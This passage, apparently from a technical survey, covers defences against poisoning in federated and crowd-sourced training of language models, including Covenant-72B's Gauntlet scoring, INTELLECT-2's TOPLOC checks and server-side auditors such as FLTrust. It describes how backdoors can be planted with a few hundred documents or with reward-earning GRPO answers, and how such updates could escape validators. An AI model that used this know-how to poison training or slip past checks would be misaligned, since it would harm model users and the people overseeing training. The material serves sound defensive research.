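Early practical systems, such as that of Garg and colleagues (2023), were largely limited to simple models like logistic regression. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handles neural networks. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model. Arun and colleagues quote the same time for a network with 125 million parameters. At that rate, a hospital that trained for 50 steps in each round would need 12.5 hours to prove each update. Researchers have also developed proofs for methods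 other than neural networks, such as *ZKBoost* (2026) for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

Liang and colleagues report much shorter times for far larger language models, but their proof covers only the finished model's performance on a test. The trainer first commits to the model. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Proving time therefore does not depend on how long training took. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These figures come from benchmarks of individual operations, so a complete proof might take longer.

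A committee could use such proofs to test updates it is not allowed to see. Like the accuracy tests in BFLC and VBFL, this would miss any backdoor that the test data did not trigger. The trainer also sees the test texts, so the auditor would need new ones each time.

### Correct training on bad data

None of these methods can prove that a participant has not falsified its private data. A hospital could label every scan of a tumour as healthy, commit to those labels, train on them exactly as prescribed and still produce a valid proof. Wang and colleagues' airline attack could pass in the same way.

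Commitments still rule out some attacks. An attacker that must prove its training can't choose the update's numbers directly, as the attack in *A Little Is Enough* does, and would have to find training data that produces them. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar method for forging a proof-of-learning, but neither they nor Fang, Jia and colleagues could make it work. They were trying to control about 270,000 numbers in a ResNet-20 update through images with only 3,072 numbers each. The table compares what a complete check of the training would catch.

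| What the participant does | Private data with a commitment | Public data assigned by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the training | Caught | Caught |
| Alters the update afterwards | Caught | Caught |
| Mislabels its examples beforehand | Passes | Caught |
| Uses data that someone else has poisoned | Passes | Passes |

A group can learn a little more about private data from further proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can ask more questions after the owner has committed to its data and model. A hospital might prove that 5% of its scans are labelled as tumours. That would expose a crude attack, but the auditor could not tell whether the right scans have that label. A laboratory could publish a commitment to its genuine results, and the hospital could prove that it used only those results. The group would then have to trust the laboratory.

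Assigning public data closes most of this gap, because participants no longer choose what they train on. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Gorbunov and colleagues, validators could catch flipped labels like any other false calculation, by recomputing the gradient with the correct labels. Whoever assembled the dataset could still have poisoned it. Honest participants would then all compute the same poisoned gradient, and recomputing it would give the same result.

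Hospitals can't use this solution without publishing the records that federated learning is supposed to protect. It suits groups that want to share computing power instead of data, such as strangers who train a language model on public text. If they use reinforcement learning, they also have to check the text that participants generate.

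## Training language models with strangers: Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2

Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2 are large language models whose developers let strangers on the internet supply part of the computing power. The training data was public, so the developers had no private records to protect. Participants in Covenant-72B trained the model and submitted updates, while those in INTELLECT-2 ran the model to produce written answers, which the developers then used to train it.

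### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B relies on Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays tokens to people who contribute to AI projects. Bittensor hosts these projects on separate "subnets", and Covenant-72B used Subnet 3.

A Gauntlet validator measures how much an update improves the model's predictions. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss L is lower when it predicts better. The validator measures the loss on a random sample D of the training text, applies a scaled-down version of the update and measures again:

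$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the update and β sets the size of the trial step. A positive score means the update helped.

Gauntlet's test resembles the accuracy tests in BFLC and VBFL but avoids their main difficulty. Participants draw their text from one public collection, so an honest participant's contribution is unlikely to look as unusual as one from a hospital with rare patients.

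A good score does not prove that a participant did any work, because participants can see one another's updates and copy them. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round. The validator calculates the LossScore once on the assigned text and once on random text. A participant who trained on the assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text. For someone who copied another update, the comparison should come out either way about equally often. A running average μ keeps track of the results:

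$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}})$$

The constant γ determines how slowly old results fade.

Validators also run checks that need less computation on more participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the participant's copy of the model must match the validator's. Each participant sends two values from every block of parameters for the validator to compare with its own. In the 2025 system, each round moved every parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so the average difference shows roughly how many rounds a participant has fallen behind. A participant fails if this estimate is above three rounds. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row would reduce it to about 24% of its starting value.

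Unlike refereed delegation, Gauntlet does not require participants to follow a prescribed calculation exactly. Lidin and colleagues want participants to compete by processing more text or improving the training settings. In a simulation, a participant who processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a higher rating than one who processed 400,000, and a participant three rounds behind soon dropped in the ratings.

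### A scoring example

Suppose a validator tests three participants. One trains honestly, one copies an honest update, and one submits an honest update with every sign reversed. The table shows how much each update reduces the loss.

| Participant | On random text | On assigned text | Sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.003 | 0.005 | + |
| Copier | 0.003 | 0.002 | − |
| Saboteur | −0.003 | −0.005 | − |

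The copier could easily have received a plus, so the running average matters more than any single round. If the honest participant gets a plus in 90% of rounds, its μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The copier's μ stays near 0 and the saboteur's near −0.8.

LossScores vary widely from round to round, even for a participant who always trains the same way, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it tests in the same round. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, and multiplies each participant's rating by μ to get a score. To set the rewards, it subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and squares the results.

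| Participant | Rating | μ | Score | Share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 90% |
| Copier | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Saboteur | 15 | −0.8 | −12 | 0% |

The copier earns something only because the saboteur scored even lower. Without the saboteur, the honest participant would receive the whole reward.

Squaring discourages people from splitting their computers between several identities. If the lowest score is 0, one participant with a score of 20 earns twice as much as two participants with 10 each earn together (400 against 100 + 100).

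The scores also determine which updates enter the model. When training a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the group averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants and ignored the rest. The validators could test only five participants' LossScores per round. With 25 participants, a validator that picked five at random would leave any given participant untested in 80% of rounds. Someone who had built up a high score could therefore send a poisoned update, and the group would probably average it in without measuring its effect. The checks that need little compute always cover the top 15, but they don't measure whether an update harms the model.

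Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that a single bad update can enter the average before the sender's score falls. To limit the damage, the 1.2-billion-parameter run scaled all updates to the same size before averaging them.

### Stake decides whose list counts

Bittensor has several validators do the scoring, and each must stake tokens. Its Yuma consensus procedure combines their scores to set participants' payments, giving more weight to validators with more stake. Dishonest or faulty validators face penalties.

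In the system that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, however, the validator with the most stake, rather than this vote, decided which updates entered the model. That validator published the list of top participants, which everyone else had to use to keep their models synchronised. It also told newcomers where to download the current model. The other validators could influence a participant's pay, but not whether its update counted. For that decision, the leading validator acted much like a central server, except that someone else could take over the role by acquiring more stake. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and suggest that later versions could decentralise it.

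### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using Gauntlet to train a 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and describes the run as the largest collaborative training run of its kind. Only approved participants could help train two earlier models, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion.

Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre graphics processors. A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. To keep communication this short, participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update and rounded each one to 2 bits. Marking each value's position took another 12 bits, so an update was about 146 times smaller than one that sent every value in 32 bits. Participants uploaded the updates to Cloudflare's cloud storage, so the blockchain did not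 have to hold them, but everyone depended on Cloudflare to deliver them.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of these updates entered the model, so Gauntlet left out about 31%. We can't tell from that percentage how many were malicious. The developers capped the number of contributors at 20 and kept more participants active than they needed so that others could replace any who dropped out. They say that Gauntlet also rejected updates that failed checks, appeared to be copies or were of low quality, but they don't say how many it rejected for each reason.

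At least 70 different identities contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner could also have controlled several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

The finished model performed about as well as two models of similar size trained in data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (2023) and K2 from the research project LLM360. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

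| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B was trained on fewer tokens than K2 (1.4 trillion) or LLaMA-2-70B (2 trillion). However, its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on selected, higher-quality text, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of text as well as the training method.

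These results show that strangers can train a useful model together under Gauntlet. They provide little evidence about resistance to deliberate poisoning, because Lidin and colleagues report no experiments with poisoned updates and no detected attacks during the run. For the final model, they scaled each update according to the median update size, which prevented anyone from dominating the average with an enormous update but would not stop a harmful update of ordinary size.

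The Covenant-72B report also does not identify who ran the validators or who held their stake. It describes a validator selecting the updates in each round, but does not specify whether the validator with the most stake still made that choice alone. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how many independent organisations would have had to act dishonestly to let a poisoned update through.

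### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after the report appeared, the developer Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the blockchain. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly manage the keys needed to upgrade the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes without consensus. Steeves also co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

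Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its community channels, and selling large amounts of tokens to put pressure on the company. Unchained also reported these accusations and said that losing the payments would have left the team with no income. The next day, Steeves denied that he could suspend payments to a subnet, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. These reports do not establish whose account is correct.

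The disagreement matters because Gauntlet encourages honest work mainly through payments. If one person could stop those payments, an honest majority of validators would not be enough to protect a project. Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, according to The Block. The value of the tokens that participants receive and validators stake therefore also depends on events unrelated to the quality of their work.

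### INTELLECT-2: strangers generate, trusted machines train

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) gave strangers less direct influence over the model. Their company, Prime Intellect, started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. The problems were 259,000 mathematics questions and 26,000 programming tasks.

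Strangers' computers, called workers, downloaded the current model and generated the answers. For each round of training, they had to supply 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in total. Prime Intellect's own cluster then calculated the updates, so a worker could influence the model's parameters only through its answers. The workers still did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

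Prime Intellect had to make sure that workers used the right model. A worker could, for example, save money by generating answers with a smaller one. Prime Intellect checked this with TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). A language model computes thousands of internal numbers for each token it processes, and the worker records a compact fingerprint of the largest ones for every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the answer through the correct model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprints.

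Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint lets the validator accept small rounding differences between honest computers. Checking an answer is also up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model must generate tokens one at a time but can process an existing answer all at once.

For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full internal numbers, according to Ong and Di Ferrante in the conference version of *TOPLOC*. A 10,000-token answer would need about 81 KB instead of 82 MB. In the developers' own tests, *TOPLOC* (2025) detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

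A valid fingerprint shows only that the worker ran the text through the right model. The worker could have generated the answer with a small model, then run it once through the large one to get the fingerprint. Validators therefore also check the probability the large model assigns to each token. Most of these probabilities should be near 1 if the large model generated the answer, but a second group appears near 0 if a smaller model did.

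Other checks prevent workers from cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1. A formula assigns problems to each worker based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and validators can repeat the calculation.

The scoring of answers seems less well protected. Workers ran the tests on programming answers and reported the resulting rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues say validators checked whether reported rewards fell within the permitted range, but they do not describe anyone repeating the tests. If nobody did, a worker could have reported that a faulty program was correct, and training would have made the model more likely to write similar programs.

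### What INTELLECT-2's ledger recorded

The ledger for INTELLECT-2 recorded the owner of the training run, the registered workers and their contributions. The workers' answers went to ordinary online storage. Each upload created an event on the ledger, which prompted validators to check the file. If the file failed, the worker lost its stake and was removed from the group.

Jaghouar and colleagues describe the validators and the training cluster as trusted. They do not mention a vote among validators, so consensus played no part in judging the answers. A central service assigned the work, and trusted servers distributed the model. Workers had to rely on Prime Intellect for all of this, much as they would rely on a central auditor. The company planned to replace the central service with a peer-to-peer network.

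INTELLECT-2 did slightly better than QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming. It scored 78.8% to QwQ-32B's 76.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 67.8% to 66.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report any tests with poisoned answers or how many files the validators rejected.

### Poisoned answers that earn full marks

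An answer can be correct and still teach the model something harmful. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, demonstrated this for GRPO, the training method behind INTELLECT-2. GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the average reward μ_r and standard deviation σ_r for all answers to the same problem:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose a group contains 12 answers, of which three are correct. Each correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's value to all of its tokens, so if a correct answer contains an irrelevant phrase, training makes that phrase more likely along with the reasoning that solved the problem.

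Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters. In the main experiments, four participants each trained their own copy of the model on everyone's answers, and one of the four was hostile.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Effect on honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds |
| Claim that 2 + 2 = 5 | Succeeded about 90% of the time |
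| Load an attacker's software library in programs | In more than 50% of answers |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

The library attack could be the most dangerous in practice, because the library's owner could make it harmful after people had started using the model. The attacks also worked when the attackers did not have the correct answers and instead used the model's most common answer from several attempts at each problem.

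The attacks' success also depended on how the group distributed problems. The phrase attack failed when everyone answered the same problems and attackers supplied a very small share of the answers. If participants answered separate problems, attackers could control all the answers to some of them, and the false equation still worked with fewer attackers. The false equation attack also required attackers to choose suitable problems, which INTELLECT-2's assignment formula would make difficult.

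### Two ways to filter answers

Blagoev and colleagues first tried rejecting any answer that contained a token outside the model's 50 most likely at that position. This stopped the fixed phrase and the software library but not the false equation, presumably because "5" is a fairly plausible token after "2 + 2 =". It also had no effect on the long answers, which the attackers had generated with the model itself and selected for length. This defence requires everyone to have the same model.

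Blagoev and colleagues also used another model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge whether each answer was correct and free of malicious content. Rejected answers earned no reward. The judge stopped the phrase and library attacks completely. The false equation spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers either, and they recommend limiting answer length to suit the task.

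In a separate test, the judge accepted only 3.75% of answers containing the phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good, honest answers. If 25 of 100 answers contained the phrase and the rest were honest, it would reject about 24 with the phrase and 19 honest ones, so only 56% of its rejections would be correct. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of honest answers but also accepted 37% of those with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

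INTELLECT-2's checks should stop some of these attacks. An inserted phrase would contain improbable tokens, which validators look for. INTELLECT-2's training also penalised answers that missed a target length, at a rate of 0.0003 per token, so a correct answer 2,000 tokens too long would have lost 0.6 of its reward of 1. But Blagoev and colleagues did not test their attacks against INTELLECT-2, and none of their attackers adapted to the defences. An attacker who did adapt could, for instance, add text designed to mislead the judge.

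If all computers produced exactly the same results and each participant published the random seed it used, a validator could repeat the generation and reject any altered answer. Blagoev and colleagues suggest using the RepOps library from Verde to make results identical across computers, but leave this to future work.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

The attackers in *Hail to the Thief* supplied a quarter of the answers in most experiments. Poisoning a language model's original training text can take a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

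The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

One participant could easily fit that much text into its share of the training. In each round of Covenant-72B, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. The 250 documents would make up 3.6% of that. An attacker could also add one document per round for 250 rounds.

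Gauntlet's LossScore would probably miss this, just as accuracy tests miss backdoors that the test data rarely triggers. Suppose that the honest participant in the scoring example also trains on a few poisoned documents. Its update still improves the model on ordinary text, so it keeps its high score. If p is the share of tokens in the sample that follow the trigger, the average change in loss is

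$$\Delta L = (1-p)\,\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,\Delta L_{\text{trigger}}$$

Even if one token in a million followed the trigger and the backdoor raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. The honest update in the example lowered it by 0.003, 300 times as much. An attacker who invents a trigger can make p equal to 0.

The claim that such an attack would work on Covenant-72B is an inference. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models centrally, and they did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters or updates from separate participants. In Covenant-72B, the group averaged each update with up to 19 others. Compression also delayed small changes, although participants carried the omitted values over to later rounds. However, an attacker who submits updates can repeat the poisoned documents any number of times or write the update's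 numbers directly.

Later honest training might weaken the backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced the poisoned text. An attacker who stayed in the group, however, could keep renewing the backdoor.

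Recomputing each participant's training would expose the extra documents, but Gauntlet deliberately lets participants vary how they train. An attacker could also evade recomputation by poisoning the public collection. Most of Covenant-72B's training text came from the web, where an attacker can publish documents without joining the group.

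## Auditing by a central server

In INTELLECT-2, one company judged the strangers' work, and in Gauntlet's original design, one validator chose which updates entered the model. A group that accepts this arrangement can skip voting and let a central auditor, a single server or organisation, decide which updates to accept. The auditor sees every update in every round and can collect its own clean data. Some of the strongest tests for poisoned updates rely on these two advantages.

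### FLTrust: a reference from clean data

Rules such as Krum and the median compare participants with one another, although any of them could be hostile. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) has the server collect a small "root dataset" known to be clean, with 100 examples by default, as an independent standard. Google, for instance, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such data.

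In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a participant would, and obtains a reference update g₀. It scores each participant's update g_i by how closely its direction matches the reference, and replaces negative scores with zero:

$$TS_i = \max\{0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\}$$

It then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, using the scores as weights:

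$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \, g_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference is (1, 0), which has length 1. Three clients send updates:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.60, 1.20) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.62 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| B | (0.25, −0.43) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | (0.50, −0.87) |
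| C | (−30, 95) | 99.6 | −0.3 | 0 | Not used |

The positive scores add up to 1.3, so A's weight is 0.8/1.3 and B's is 0.5/1.3. The combined update is (0.68, 0.04). A plain average would have been (−9.4, 31.9).

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of the clients hostile. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the model misclassified after 100 clients trained it on non-IID data. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

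| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 25 | 18 |
| Label flipping | 21 | 56 | 45 | 18 |
| Fang and colleagues, against Krum | 24 | 90 | 64 | 18 |
| Fang and colleagues, against trimmed mean | 81 | 51 | 75 | 20 |
| Designed against FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 82 | 20 |

The attackers in the last row knew the rule, every honest update and how each one scored against the reference. A backdoor attack with enlarged updates also failed under FLTrust, succeeding on 2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96% under the median.

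FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because the server computes its own reference, which attackers cannot outvote. On CIFAR-10, it withstood the attack designed against it with up to 60% of the clients hostile, enough to control a committee that decides by majority. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes a strongly convex problem and the same data distribution for everyone. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of root examples. For a model with 270,000 parameters and 100 examples, that factor is about 52, so the guarantee is of little use for such a model.

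The root dataset also has to represent the task. When Cao and colleagues raised one class's share of the CIFAR-10 root dataset from 10% to 60%, the error under the attack designed against FLTrust rose from 20% to 68%. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing, even without attackers. A small dataset can also miss rare cases. If one patient in a thousand has a disease, a random sample of 100 patients has a 90% chance of including nobody with it. A hospital that specialises in the disease may then get a low score for an honest update.

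Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and they did not test *A Little Is Enough*. In PoCQ's non-IID experiment, updates made with that attack had an average cosine of 0.692 with the reference direction, compared with 0.226 for honest updates. If FLTrust's reference produced the same values, attackers who made up 20% of the group would receive 43% of the weight:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.692}{0.2 \times 0.692 + 0.8 \times 0.226} \approx 0.43$$

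### FLDetector: comparing participants with their own past

A server that sees the same participants every round can also check whether each one behaves consistently. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, the server predicts each client's next gradient from its last one:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here w_t is the shared model in round t, and Ĥ estimates how quickly gradients change as the model moves. The server calculates Ĥ from the combined updates of earlier rounds and uses the same estimate for every client.

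Suppose Ĥ is 2 and the model's only parameter has moved by −0.10. An honest client that sent 0.50 last time should now send about 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. An attacker who reverses the same client's gradients would have sent −0.50 and would now send −0.30. For the attacker, the server predicts −0.50 − 0.20 = −0.70, which differs from the value sent by 0.40.

The server divides each client's error by the total for that round and averages the results over ten rounds to get the client's score. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training. An honest hospital with unusual data can pass this test as long as its updates are predictable.

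Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector with 28% of the clients hostile. On CIFAR-10, the server combined updates by taking the median:

| Attack | Measure | Without FLDetector | With FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Accuracy (65.8% without attack) | 27.8% | 65.9% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | Backdoor success | 91.2% | 2.4% |
| Backdoor split among attackers | Backdoor success | 93.5% | 1.9% |
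| Backdoor with *A Little Is Enough* | Backdoor success | 95.2% | 1.8% |

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every attacker. It wrongly removed at most 3% of honest clients when the server used Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, but up to 20% when the server used plain averaging. With 84 attackers among 300 clients, a 20% error rate would remove 43 honest clients, so about two-thirds of the removals would be correct.

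The server does not need the participants' data for this test, but like recomputation, the test looks for departures from the prescribed training. It therefore has a similar weakness, because an attacker who trains correctly on the same mislabelled examples in every round should be as predictable as any other participant. The consistent updates in *PoisonedFL* may also be easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues report that FLDetector caught attacks designed to match its predictions, and point out that attackers who match them more closely do less damage.

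Later tests suggest that the original results were somewhat optimistic. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports detection scores of 0.65 to 1.00 for FLDetector and 0.70 to 0.91 for FLTrust. FLDetector performed worse when clients' data differed strongly, because the server could not predict their updates well. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers usually test defences separately and against few attacks. They built a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences to let others compare them under the same conditions.

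### BaFFLe: a vote without a ledger

A central server can also use votes from participants. In each round of *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients test the combined model on their private data. The server counts their votes and returns to the previous model if enough clients report a problem.

Each client compares the new model with about 20 earlier ones that the group accepted. It measures how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusually large. A backdoor that makes the model label certain cars as birds may also change how it classifies other cars, so a client can detect the backdoor without having an example of the trigger.

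Andreina and colleagues compared votes by clients with a test that the server ran alone, in experiments where one attacker tried to replace the shared model with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, with five votes needed to reject a model, both methods caught every poisoned model, but the clients rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models and the server rejected 11% to 19%. The researchers also tested attackers who first checked that their model passed the same test on their own data. The clients and the server voting together caught all of these attacks, while the server alone missed a third in two of three set-ups. The clients' varied data gave the group better evidence, and using it didn't require a ledger.

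On FEMNIST, BaFFLe missed every attack when clients compared the new model with ten earlier ones, but caught every attack when they used twenty. An attacker might also escape detection by introducing a backdoor gradually, keeping each change within the normal range. Andreina and colleagues tested only sudden replacement of the model.

Hostile voters are also a problem for BaFFLe. On the hardest attacks, up to half of the honest clients judged the model wrongly, so if three of the ten voters are hostile, the other seven may cast only three or four correct votes. Andreina and colleagues calculate from this that BaFFLe can tolerate up to three hostile voters out of ten. If 20% of all clients are hostile, a random draw of ten voters will exceed that limit in about 12% of rounds.

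Each selected client downloads about 200 MB of earlier models, at about 10 MB per model. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce the download to about 20 MB.

### How many attackers to expect

If 1% of clients are hostile instead of 20%, the chance that BaFFLe draws four or more hostile voters falls from 12% to about one in 500,000. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that attackers in large deployed systems would control far smaller shares of the clients than researchers usually assume in experiments, and that simple defences would then stop most attacks on overall accuracy.

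A phone keyboard with a million users illustrates their argument. An attacker would need to control 200,000 phones to reach the 20% that Cao and colleagues assumed. If the attacker controls 1,000 phones and the server picks 1,000 at random each round, on average one of the attacker's phones takes part. If the server limits the size of every update and this phone sends the reverse of its honest update, it cancels out one honest update from another phone and slows the model's progress by about 0.2%.

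However, the estimate assumes that creating false identities is difficult. An attacker who could register 250,000 fake phones alongside the million real ones would control 20% of the total without taking over anyone's device. The estimate also does not apply to small groups, since one hostile member among ten hospitals makes up 10% of the group.

A low estimate is also less reassuring about backdoors, which Bagdasaryan, Wang and their colleagues planted with very few participants.

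### What the server must be trusted with

Central auditing creates little extra work for participants. With FLTrust, they do nothing beyond ordinary federated learning, and the server only has to train on its 100 examples and compare the updates. However, participants give the server considerable power.

A central server that audits contributions has access to the participants' updates, which can leak private data. The server could also announce a model that it did not compute by the agreed rule, because participants see only the result. If the server goes down or its owner ends the project, training stops.

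The server can also favour some participants without breaking the rule. A company that runs FLTrust could reduce a rival hospital's influence by leaving the hospital's main type of patient out of the root dataset. The formula would then give the hospital a low weight, and the hospital could not tell whether this was deliberate. The company would be just as hard to catch if it dropped the hospital's updates and blamed a network fault.

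### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, which FLTrust and FLDetector need. BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, avoids this conflict by testing only the combined model, so it cannot identify which client corrupted the model.

Participants can instead prove that a hidden update has a certain property, usually that its size does not exceed a limit. Each participant commits to its update and supplies a zero-knowledge proof of this, and the server includes only updates with valid proofs in the sum. If the limit is 1, the update of −3.22 from the three-client example would fail, but an update of −1.00 would pass. Averaging −1.00 with the honest updates of 0.10 and 0.12 gives −0.26, whereas averaging −3.22 with them gives −1.00. The proof limits the damage but does not reveal that the third update points the wrong way.

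*Robust blockchain-based federated learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such systems. RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) and ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) work with a single server but rely on proofs with high overhead. Akram and colleagues consider ACORN's overhead too high for practical use. Other systems avoid this problem by dividing the work between two servers, which participants must trust not to collude. EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) checks updates through a joint computation. Akram and colleagues accept that it works in practice but note that it has no proof that training will converge.

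A server can also compute a robust rule on encrypted updates, but this is slow. SABLE, by Choffrut and colleagues (2023), calculates the trimmed mean without decrypting anyone's update. With 15 clients and a model of 79,510 parameters, each aggregation took 1,040 seconds (about 17 minutes).

### Making a central operator checkable

Trusted hardware is a faster way to test updates while hiding them from the operator. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. The operator publishes the program's source code, and the processor signs a hash of the loaded program. A hospital can compile the published code, check that the hashes match and then encrypt its update so that only this program can read it. The program could apply FLTrust and release only the new model.

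The operator then cannot read the updates or change the rule unnoticed, but it can still block a hospital's messages, switch the machine off, or choose a biased root dataset. Everyone also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the program may contain mistakes.

A tamper-evident log makes it harder for the operator to conceal what it did. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing the record of round 12 would change every later hash, and a participant who had kept the latest 32-byte hash would notice. For each round, the log could hold the program's hash and commitments to the root dataset and the updates. If a hospital later suspected unfair treatment, an auditor with access to the files could check them against the log and recompute the hospital's weight.

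The operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each half of the group. Participants can detect this by comparing their latest hashes with one another or with an independent witness. Unlike with a ledger, they don't all need to store the record or vote on each entry. But the log only provides evidence and cannot force the operator to include an update or continue training.

Google's confidential federated computations combine trusted hardware with public logs so that outsiders can check which programs process data from people's phones. The system is mainly designed to protect privacy, and the hardware does not detect whether an update is harmful.

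### Robust rules inside a blockchain's trusted hardware

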